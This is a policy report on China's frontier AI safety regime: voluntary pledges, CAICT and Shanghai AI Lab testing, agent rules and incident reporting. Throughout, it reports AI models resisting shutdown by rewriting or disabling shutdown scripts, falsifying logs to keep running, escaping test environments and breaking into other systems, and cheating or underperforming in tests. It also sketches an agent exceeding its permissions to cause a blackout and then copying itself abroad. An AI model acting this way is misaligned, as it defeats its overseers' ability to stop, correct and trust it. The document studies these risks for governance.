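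The results CAICT published in 2025 were narrower, mainly covering hallucination and the safety of coding models, according to Concordia AI. CAICT found that language models made things up in more than 10% of their output, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30%. In a joint test with Ant Group, 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 involved sensitive categories. When testers tried to coax another Chinese reasoning model into producing harmful content, its rate of harmful output rose by 200%, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

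CAICT's test of 15 coding models, two of which it rated high-risk, was more closely related to severe risks. CAICT turned fragments of real open-source projects into more than 15,000 test items, covering nine programming languages and 13 methods of attack. Nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek.

All three companies had signed the pledge seven months earlier. Commitment II requires companies to test their models but sets no standard for the models to meet, so a high-risk rating does not break the pledge. CAICT also anonymises most of its results, so customers often can't tell which company's model did badly.

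Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, which matters to a tester that depends on volunteers. But it also means that a company with a bad result faces little public pressure to improve.

At the alliance's meeting on 3 February 2026, CAICT unveiled version 2.0 of the benchmark, which added frontier risks, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). CAICT then invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests covered, among other things, the security of coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms developers use to build large models.

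The usefulness of a certificate depends on the test behind it. A phone maker's certificate for its AI smartphone does not show whether the underlying model would resist being shut down. Registration is also voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to register.

CAICT wrote the pledge, collected the disclosures, runs the tests and issues the certificates. Having one body do all this makes it easier to turn promises into tests, but CAICT also needs companies to keep volunteering. An independent evaluator could check its results if CAICT published them with the models' names.

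### The agent commitments of 2026

CAICT's first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

In early February 2026, 13 companies signed a separate set of AIIA commitments on agent safety. This put agents back into the alliance's pledges six months after the drafters removed them from Commitment VI. When the agent software OpenClaw spread rapidly in China soon afterwards, the AIIA focused on the cloud companies that host it, collecting their best practices and running security tests.

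Another body, the China Internet Association, released a pact in July 2026 on how agents collect, process and use personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcano Engine were among its 31 initial signatories, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). More than twice as many companies signed it as had signed the agent safety commitments, but it deals with privacy, so it would not cover an agent that broke into a power station's control system without touching personal data.

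## The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework and what its tests found

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the Frontier Framework). Under it, developers should suspend a model's development or release if the risks become unacceptable. The industry pledge of December 2024 sets no point at which a company has to stop. Also in July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models against the Frontier Framework and concluded that none posed unacceptable risks.

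The "version 1.5" of February 2026 is a new round of tests, not a revision of the rules. The two organisations published version 2.0 in July 2026. In November, Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, adapted it for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains which parts of version 2.0 still work once a developer has given up control of a model.

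### Red lines and yellow lines

A *red line* is an outcome that the Frontier Framework treats as unacceptable. A *yellow line* is an early warning that a model could help cause such an outcome. For example, a red line might be a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity, and a yellow line might be a model's ability to find a flaw in unfamiliar software and write a working attack without help. Most of the practical work depends on the yellow lines, because testers can check for that ability on an isolated computer but can't test for the blackout itself.

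Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Developers place a model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses the model and how.
- **Red:** the developer suspends development, release or both until it has reduced the risk.

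To choose a zone, a developer considers three things together: the *deployment environment* (where people use the model and under what supervision), the *threat source* (such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself), and the *enabling capability* (the skill without which the harm could not happen). Shanghai AI Lab calls this E-T-C analysis.

### The six steps

1. The developer identifies the risks. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's web page, sorts them into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Loss of control includes a passive kind, in which people gradually give up oversight without the AI doing anything to undermine it.
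2. It sets red and yellow lines for each serious risk.
3. It analyses the model before development, before release and afterwards, to find out whether it has crossed a yellow line.
4. It evaluates the results and assigns a zone. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the analysis.
5. It mitigates the risks. In the yellow zone, version 2.0 relies on checking users' identities, filtering what goes into and comes out of the model, and overseeing where customers deploy it.
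6. It governs the process through risk committees, review boards and clear lines of responsibility.

### One biological risk, from scenario to decision

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at working out why laboratory experiments fail. It plans to run the model on its own servers and offer it to anyone with an email address. Its safety team worries about a small group with some biology training that wants to grow a dangerous pathogen. The group has found rough instructions in published papers, but its cultures keep dying and it doesn't know why.

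The threat source here is a motivated group that lacks expertise, and the deployment environment is an open website. The red line is the group producing a weapon with the model's help. The enabling capability is troubleshooting. Tse and colleagues tell developers to pay particular attention to such "bottleneck" capabilities, because whether a plot can succeed largely depends on them.

The team gives the model laboratory protocols with planted errors and counts how many errors the model finds. It also asks directly for dangerous information and records how often the model refuses. The model finds most of the errors and refuses 80% of the requests. The team decides that these results cross the yellow line, so the company adds identity checks, filters questions about certain pathogens and limits detailed troubleshooting to laboratories it knows. It then tests the model again. If the remaining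 risk is tolerable, the company can launch the model with these controls. If the testers can still get enough help to make the plot realistic, the model belongs in the red zone and the company suspends the launch.

Publishing the model's weights would change the answer, because all these controls run on the company's servers. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after retraining it. They point out that retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. The same model could therefore be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download.

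They also add a fourth consideration, society's resilience. For instance, a country whose DNA suppliers screen their orders can cope with a more capable model than a country whose suppliers don't. This makes sense for a service that operates in one country but is hard to apply to open weights, which people can also download in places with no screening.

### The tests of July 2025

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, all from Alibaba or DeepSeek. The others came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirteen of the 18 were open-weight.

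| Risk area | What the tests involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyber offence** | Breaking into servers to find a hidden piece of text; going from a software flaw to a working attack | All green |
| **Biological and chemical risks** | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; answering or refusing questions about hazards | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models |
| **Persuasion and manipulation** | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most yellow |
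| **Deception and scheming** | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in a test | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| **Uncontrolled AI research** | Appearing to follow the assigned goal of a development task while secretly pursuing another | All green |
| **Self-replication** | Copying the model's weights, code and software environment to another machine without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
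| **Collusion** | Several agents working together to defraud people | No zone |

Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. The lab did not assign collusion a zone because it classes it as a systemic risk, which depends on more than a single model's capabilities.

The lab's tests neither showed nor ruled out that most of the models could help with a biological weapon. The lab said it would need more detailed threat scenarios to assess the risk further.

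The "all green" result for uncontrolled AI research is also narrower than it seems, because the lab defines this risk as a model secretly working towards a goal of its own. A model could pass and still be good enough at research to speed up AI development far beyond what its operators can follow.

The lab tested OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It describes its sample as recent frontier models, but each of these companies already offered a more powerful model. The results therefore don't show that the strongest models of July 2025 would have stayed out of the red zone.

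The framework calls for controlled deployment of models with yellow results, such as those for persuasion, but all 18 models were already on general release. Anyone could download 13 of them, so their developers could not have recalled those models in response to the results.

Shanghai AI Lab follows what it calls the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should improve as fast as capability, like a line rising at 45 degrees. Its own results suggest that safety wasn't keeping up. Safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually fell in newer models, though the cyber results stayed green.

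The lab measured the models' general abilities with 12 benchmarks, including well-known public ones such as GPQA Diamond, which consists of very hard science questions. Where it could, it reused scores from a public leaderboard. Developers may have trained their models on such questions, deliberately or not, which would make the models look more capable than they are. The zones depend on the separate risk tests rather than on these benchmarks. AI45Lab has since published an online testing toolkit with more than 25 datasets, including benchmarks from this work. Outsiders can use it to repeat tests, but developers can also use it to train models to pass them.

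### The update of February 2026

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses more complex cyberattack scenarios and tests how well newly released models can persuade other models. It also proposes and tests ways to reduce the risks.

The lab's new tests for uncontrolled AI research looked at agents that add to their own memory and tools as they work. An agent might save a shortcut that breaks a rule, find that it works, and reuse it in later tasks. The lab calls this "mis-evolution". It is a realistic danger for agents that run for weeks, but the 2025 tests dealt with secret goals, so comparing the two rounds can't show whether the risk from uncontrolled AI research has grown.

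The update covers five areas: cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It omits biological and chemical risks, the area where the lab had been least able to reach a conclusion and had asked for deeper assessment.

### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Shanghai AI Lab's reports each assess risks at one point in time, so they differ from Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which launched in November 2025 to track cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control over time. Concordia AI argues in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* that developers' assessments of their own models lack common standards and independent verification, and that occasional outside tests don't track changes. The platform's first round covered 50 models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and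 DeepSeek. Concordia AI describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

Each model gets a risk index that combines its capabilities with the strength of its safeguards. If two models are equally good at writing attack code, but one refuses most malicious requests and the other usually helps, the second gets a higher index. A third model that never refuses but can barely write code would be less of a concern than the second.

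The index makes trends easy to follow, but a very capable model with strong safeguards could score about the same as a mediocre model with weak ones. The two may well be about equally risky if they run on their developers' servers, but if both are open-weight, the capable one is much more dangerous because users can remove its safeguards.

Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse. They can write thousands of malicious requests, reward the model for refusing them and measure the result. But a model may escape control during a legitimate task, which it should not refuse. China's filing test, which checks refusals but not loss of control, gives Chinese developers another reason to work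 on refusals first.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This is compatible with its May finding that safeguards had improved, since capabilities may have grown faster.

Some of the increase may reflect changes in the tests or the scoring rather than in the models, because Concordia AI reported it just after introducing a new version of the platform. The index is also not a probability, so a severalfold rise doesn't mean that a catastrophe is several times as likely. The platform is a private initiative and no Chinese rule refers to its thresholds, so crossing them did not oblige anyone to act.

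### Shutdown tests on DeepSeek's models

In autumn 2026, two groups in Beijing published detailed tests of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek commissioned one set of tests, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed and ran these tests and interpreted the results. It agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings.

*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the assessment covered cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. The testers had "black-box" access, meaning they could send the model requests but could not examine its inner workings. In one group of tests, the model could reach its shutdown script. It rewrote the script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't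 Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The researchers stressed that this happened in scripted tests, not in real use.

The other group, Fangcun AI, tested a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, without money or special access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it.

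The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and did not treat the shutdown as an order. Fangcun's researchers interpret the result similarly. This behavior is less alarming than a drive to survive, and a developer can reduce it by adding one sentence to the model's instructions. But operators would have to include that sentence every time, and 2% is still a high rate for a model that runs millions of tasks.

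The two results support each other, although the similar figures of 40% and 39% are probably a coincidence, since the models and tests were different. Fangcun also warned that its model often seemed to recognise it was being tested, so it could behave better or worse in normal use.

Concordia AI's result also bears on the framework for open weights that it published with Z.AI in the same month. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of the risks that open release makes worse because they saw no substantial evidence that it does, and they promised to add it if such evidence appeared. But people who download the model do not get the guardrails that cut the rate from 40% to 12%, because those are part of the hosted service. One set of scripted tests is not conclusive, but it is the kind of evidence they said would lead them to add the risk.

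### Who decides where the lines go?

The thresholds rest on expert judgement. Shanghai AI Lab called its lines "preliminary" in 2025. Tse and colleagues advise developers to weigh the environment, the threat source, the capability and society's resilience together rather than test each separately.

Relying on judgement makes sense because a fixed pass mark on a benchmark soon goes out of date, and a score of 70% on a biology test doesn't show whether someone could make a pathogen. But judgement makes the lines harder to enforce. Two competent teams could put the troubleshooting model from the earlier example in different zones, and a company under pressure to launch would prefer the team that chose yellow.

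A small group of people sets these lines and applies them. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI co-wrote the framework. Shanghai AI Lab also ran its main tests, while Concordia AI runs the monitoring platform, wrote the open-weight version with one developer and accepted a commission from another. The terms of the DeepSeek assessment were good, and its embarrassing result suggests that Concordia AI did not soften its findings. Still, the evidence would be stronger if more groups worked without developers' money, as Fangcun does.

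### Has any developer adopted it?

Z.AI has gone furthest by helping to write the open-weight version. It had also released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026, citing the risk of dual use. It first let vetted security partners try the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

This is the closest any Chinese developer has come to delaying a release in the way the Frontier Framework recommends. But Tse and colleagues present it as an example of staged release and do not claim the framework caused it. The release came three months before the open-weight version.

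DeepSeek published its own risk policy on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the Frontier Framework. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the policy restricts when the company will openly release its model weights. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, making a separate comparison for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control.

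| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| **L2** | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without guardrails and approval by an ethics committee |
| **L3** | Level with the leading closed models or ahead of them | Release only if the analysis documents a safety margin below the red lines |

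DeepSeek has borrowed the idea of red lines but added its own trigger, which depends on what competitors have released. If another company released a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, a DeepSeek model that was almost as helpful would count as L1, and the policy would not require a red-line analysis.

DeepSeek could reply that such a model adds little danger, because anyone can already download the other one. Tse and colleagues accept this argument for a single release. But they warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, and advise developers to review the cumulative trend. Without such a review, DeepSeek's threshold would rise with every dangerous model somebody else released.

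The policy is too new to have delayed anything. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 13 August, more than three months before Concordia AI published its assessment. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses for its most capable models, so outsiders may not be able to check its decisions.

Use of the framework outside China is also hard to trace. A Tsinghua University page describes the 2025 test report by Chen, Lu and colleagues as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but names none of them.

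Companies may be doing more in private. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a report that DeepSeek had evaluated its systems for frontier risks without disclosing the scope or timing. Experts said the authorities' vigilance about AI threats leads companies to keep quiet to avoid damaging confidence in their products. American developers, by contrast, have used published risk assessments to help attract investors.

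Chinese companies publish very few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results by the day of their launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The percentage makes the record look somewhat worse than it is, because the count goes back to 2021 and includes many models too weak to pose a severe risk.

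SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Ten weeks later, Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered them all.

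## AI agents, incidents and emergency response

The shutdown tests on DeepSeek's models took place in scripted settings, but by early 2026 many people in China were already giving AI agents access to real files, accounts and servers. In May the government issued its first policy on agents, and in June it approved work on a mandatory safety standard for them. Until the standard takes effect, a serious incident involving an agent would fall mainly under China's rules for cybersecurity incidents and its general emergency plans.

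### OpenClaw and the official warnings

OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to a user's computer or a rented server, so the model can read files, browse the web and run other programs. It spread rapidly in China in early 2026. Chinese users called running it "lobster farming", after its mascot.

Concordia AI reports that the authorities reacted within weeks. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw. In mid-March the emergency response centre CNCERT warned of malicious plugins, agents that misunderstand what their users want, and hidden instructions on web pages that could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could help spread misinformation. The manual's title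 received more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

CNCERT followed up with separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring and removing the software. All of this was advisory, and the agent commitments that the industry alliance had by then were also voluntary.

### The agent policy of May 2026

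On 8 May the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry jointly issued "implementation opinions" on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) contains a full translation. The policy defines agents as intelligent systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The definition has no capability threshold, so it covers both a shopping assistant and an agent built on the country's strongest model.

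Much of the policy promotes agents. It lists 19 areas of use, including power dispatch, medical diagnosis and the courts. It also supports the State Council's "AI plus" plan, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027.

The policy's section on safety sorts decisions into three groups: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's permission, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what the agent decides and to overrule it. The policy doesn't specify which decisions belong in each group, so a developer can't tell from it whether an agent may make a payment without asking.

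The policy also calls for tools that improve the ability to discover "non-compliant" behaviour by an agent, intervene in it, block it and recover from it. Suppose an agent that orders hospital supplies starts buying from an unapproved company. Monitoring software could notice the unusual order and make the agent wait for a member of staff. If the agent went ahead anyway, the software could block the payment. Recovery might mean reversing any payment that got through and restoring the agent's earlier settings.

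Recovery is the hardest of the four because some harm can't be undone, such as when an agent sends patient records to strangers. Researchers at Tianjin University have built a system called AIR that detects an incident while an agent is working and guides the agent in containing and repairing the damage. It succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests, according to AI Safety in China. But AIR relies on the agent to carry out the repairs, so it would be unreliable if the agent were resisting control.

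Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, wrote that the rules "require" developers to improve these four abilities. The original Chinese sentence, which Sinocism prints beside an English translation, is weaker. It appears in a passage on building up the technology and sets a goal for developing tools, but it is not addressed to developers and gives no deadline.

### What "loss of operational control" means

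The policy mentions "loss of operational control" once, without defining it, at the end of a list of security risks that includes data poisoning, privacy leaks and system vulnerabilities. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), published the same day, an official said that agents' autonomy and broad permissions had led to privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控).

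In that context, the phrase probably means that an agent does something its user didn't want, for whatever reason. An agent that deletes the wrong folder might count, even if its user switches it off a minute later. This is much broader than loss of control in the sense of a system that nobody can stop or correct.

DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* notes that "controllability" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi spoke explicitly of loss of control at the conference in July 2026, the first time he is known to have mentioned that risk for AI in particular. Even so, DigiChina finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended.

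According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts consider catastrophic scenarios involving agents overstated. They argue that these scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, but in practice people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and shut it down. The argument is good when a carefully run company is using the agent. It is weaker when an OpenClaw user has handed over every password, and weaker still when the agent can reach its own shutdown software, as DeepSeek's models could in the shutdown tests.

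### How far the policy binds

Trivium China describes the document as high-level opinions that lay the groundwork for regulation. The document contains no penalties or start date for duties, and it did not immediately create new legal obligations for companies launching products such as office assistants.

Agents in sensitive sectors may be subject to binding requirements later. Under the policy, the CAC and those sectors' regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply filing, testing and product recalls in line with existing laws and standards. Recalls would be useful for a service that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it everywhere at once. For everyday uses such as entertainment and office work, the policy relies on self-assessment, reporting and supervision by platforms.

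This division makes sense for most harms, since a faulty agent can do more damage in a hospital than in a game. It fits loss of control less well, because an office agent built on a very capable model could break into a hospital's network even if no one had classified it as a medical agent.

### The mandatory standard

The document that could bind developers, a mandatory national standard for AI agents, is still at an early stage. China's standards agency approved the project for this standard, called "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application", on 27 June 2026. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) lists it first among 29 projects.

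The notice gives the drafters 18 months, so they should finish around the end of 2027. The standard could take effect later, since companies usually get time to adapt to a new mandatory standard. The CAC is in charge and TC260 manages the work. The named drafters are China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT.

The notice does not describe the contents beyond the title. The word "application" suggests the drafters will focus on agents in use rather than on how the models behind them are trained. According to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026), the standard would extend Chinese AI rules beyond content moderation and training data to systems that can act on their own. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

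TC260's other work gives some idea of what the standard might include. In spring 2026 the committee published a 90-page report on agents, which identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. AI Safety in China found that the report dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also recommended limiting agents' autonomy and giving people ways to intervene. According to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), a separate draft on how agents handle data calls for two people to verify high-impact operations where necessary, for instance in critical infrastructure.

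TC260 has also issued softer guidance in the meantime. On 1 July it published security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents (Digital Policy Alert, *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*, 2026). Four weeks later it asked for comments on a draft guide to safe interaction between agents (Digital Policy Alert, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation*, 2026).

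Identity codes could help investigators find out whose agent caused an incident. In July officials issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries and published seven non-binding national standards on how agents recognise and work with one another (Lin and Zhang, 2026, *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*). The codes will help less with the agents that worry people most, because a criminal would not register an agent, and an agent that had escaped its operator might not present its code.

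### Wang Lihong's warning

On 1 September 2026, the CAC official Wang Lihong warned about frontier models that escape their tests and attack real systems. In July, OpenAI's agents had already escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models.

Wang described a danger that begins in a developer's lab, possibly before release. The May policy does little to address this danger because it grades agents by where people use them. The mandatory standard may have the same gap if the drafters take its title literally.

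Senior officials did not all focus on the same danger. In mid-September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. His concern was foreign models being used as weapons. Stronger network defences would do much to reduce that risk, but less to reduce the risk of a model escaping from one of China's own laboratories.

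### A blackout, hour by hour

Suppose a regional electricity company uses an agent to schedule repairs. One winter evening, to finish a job faster, the agent uses permissions nobody meant to give it and disables part of the control network. About 400,000 homes lose power. Three hours later, engineers cut off the agent's access and restore the supply.

The company must first report the incident under the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, a CAC rule in force since 1 November 2025. The measures cover harm from software faults as well as from attacks. They sort incidents into four grades and require reports on all but the lowest.

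| Who runs the affected network | Whom they tell first | Deadline | If the incident is in the top two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | The authority that protects their sector, and the police | 1 hour | The authority tells the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central Party and government departments | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
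| Everyone else | The provincial office of the CAC | 4 hours | The provincial office tells the national CAC within 1 hour |

The electricity company would normally fall in the first row. If everyone meets the deadlines, the CAC learns of the incident within an hour and a half, while the power is still out. The company has 30 days after dealing with the incident to submit a full report. Regulators can punish late or false reports, with heavier penalties if a delay led to serious harm.

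The agent developer's position is less clear, because the duty falls on whoever runs the affected network, and the developer's own network may be working perfectly. The developer's main guidance is TC260's emergency response guidelines for generative AI services, published on 22 September 2025, which are not binding in themselves. According to AI Safety in China, under the guidelines a provider should have a response team, hold drills and monitor its model for anomalies. When an incident occurs, the provider should grade it, contain it by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators if it is significant. It should then carry out an audit.

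The guidelines cover incidents involving content, data and cyberattacks. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) emphasises content in its headline, and the guidelines class even a chatbot's sharing of hacking techniques as a content incident. They have no category for an agent that acts against its operator's wishes, so the blackout would probably have to be classed as a cyberattack even though no one carried out an attack.

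The provider grades the incident by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Level 1, the highest, includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security, and Level 2 includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. A blackout of this size would probably be Level 1 or Level 2.

If the agent had also copied itself to a server abroad before the engineers cut it off, the copy might be the more dangerous part of the incident, even if it had done nothing yet. On its own, though, it would score low on all three criteria, which measure damage already done. TC260 could fix this by adding a fourth criterion for whether anyone can still stop the system.

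The deadlines also work only if the operator knows what happened. Researchers from China Mobile and a Beijing university tested ten frontier models as agents on tasks they could complete only by taking a harmful action. When an agent detected that it might be shut down, it could falsify its logs and hide errors to keep running. Eight of the ten models misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. China Mobile is helping to draft the mandatory standard, so its researchers could explain to the drafters why an agent should not be able to edit its own logs.

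### The emergency plans

Once the CAC has the report, the National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Plan of 2017, which also has four levels, would guide the response. For the most serious incidents, the government sets up a national headquarters to direct the work, and the emergency office is staffed around the clock.

This plan sits under the national plan for emergencies of every kind, from floods to epidemics, which the Party and the State Council revised in February 2025 and which now mentions AI safety. Separate plans give the details for particular emergencies, including large blackouts. In the imagined case, officials would therefore have well-rehearsed procedures for restoring electricity and reasonable ones for securing the network, but they would have to improvise the search for the copied agent. If the foreign server were in the United States, they would also need a way to warn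 the Americans quickly, which is the purpose of an incident channel between the two governments.

According to Concordia AI, a group of legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed writing this kind of preparation into law. Their proposal would have developers monitor for catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or cascading failures, and take measures to prevent them. It explicitly includes agents.

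### Would the public find out?

The incident reporting measures require reports to the authorities but not to the public. Colville, who reviewed Chinese laboratories' technical papers in October 2026, asked whether a Chinese developer would disclose an incident like the one at Hugging Face. He noted that the United States has no comprehensive federal disclosure requirement either. But in the American case, the victim went public first and OpenAI then published its own account. He thinks disclosure by either the victim or the developer is less reliable in China.

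Z.AI's experience supports him. The company had published a list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, all of which it said were already public. It later removed the list and said that future findings would appear through state databases. Keeping a new vulnerability secret until someone has fixed it makes sense, but that reasoning does not apply to vulnerabilities that are already public.

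In their papers, Xiaomi, Z.AI and DeepSeek all reported that agents had used their test environments' network access to look for answers outside those environments. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training. DeepSeek gave the most detail, including that its model had tried to forge official system instructions and had brought down internal systems. MiniMax discussed how its models cheat on mathematical proofs but did not say whether they also try to leave their test environments.

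None of the papers describes a model that broke out of a properly secured environment or harmed another organisation's systems. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* mentions at least 20 studies of deception and rule-breaking by agents running on Chinese models, but likewise no evidence that any had escaped its operators' control on its own. However, researchers said that Kimi K3 had got past a test environment of the UK AI Security Institute in August. Colville wrote in October that no outside evaluator had shown a Chinese model breaking through a properly configured test environment. Both statements can be true only if the institute's environment had a flaw.

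Chinese models may simply have caused no such incident. They are less capable than the best American ones, and weaker agents have fewer ways to escape. But the papers can't show whether this is so, because companies choose what to put in them and would most like to hide the incidents that matter most. Even the official reports could miss a lot. If a model crashes its developer's own servers for an afternoon, the incident may not reach the reporting threshold, although regulators could learn more from it than from another database theft.

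Confidential reporting has advantages. A company may be more honest with a regulator than with the press, and the CAC could know of a serious incident within hours. The arrangement works if the authorities pass the lessons on. They did so promptly with OpenClaw, but it came from abroad, so warning people about it did not embarrass any Chinese laboratory.

On 30 September 2026 the AI scientist Zeng Yi warned in *Study Times*, a newspaper for Party officials, that AI could have its own "Chernobyl moment". He listed covering up problems with "information silos" among the habits that would make one certain. The disclosure duty planned for the general AI law could help prevent such cover-ups, but it would cover the cases in the laboratories' papers only if the law counted a failed escape as an incident.

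## Open-weight models and the October 2026 export rules

Open-weight models are the hardest case for China's policy on severe risks because nobody can take back files that people have already downloaded. Product recalls, which Chinese regulators plan to use for some AI agents, would not work on them. Filing, the main regulatory tool, applies to public services and not to downloads. Many of China's best models are open-weight, and the leadership encourages developers to share them. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed export rules that would give the state a formal say over some open-weight releases.

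### What a developer gives up

Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer block a dangerous customer, and users can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. The CAC can order a company in Beijing to close its chatbot, but it has no power over copies of the model running in other countries.

In October 2026, researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

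DeepSeek's safeguards were weak even when left in place. AI Under Heaven reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had found users could get past the cybersecurity safeguards by asking again. The institute also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got out of its test environment in August. Ding and Anderson write that Kimi K3 did not then try to break into other companies' websites, unlike some American models that summer.

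### Why the state backs open models

The Chinese government supported open source before the current models existed. In 2021 it made encouraging institutions to open-source their code a priority in the 14th Five-Year Plan, arguing that this sped up scientific and technological development, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and quickly overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard. The next day, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping himself urged his audience to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), but also warned about AI's risks. AI Under Heaven notes that his phrase, "open source and openness" (开源开放), is a political slogan from 2017 that covers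 more than open-weight models. It is not a promise that every Chinese model will stay open. Two days after the speech, though, Alibaba announced that Qwen-3.8 would be open, unlike the previous version.

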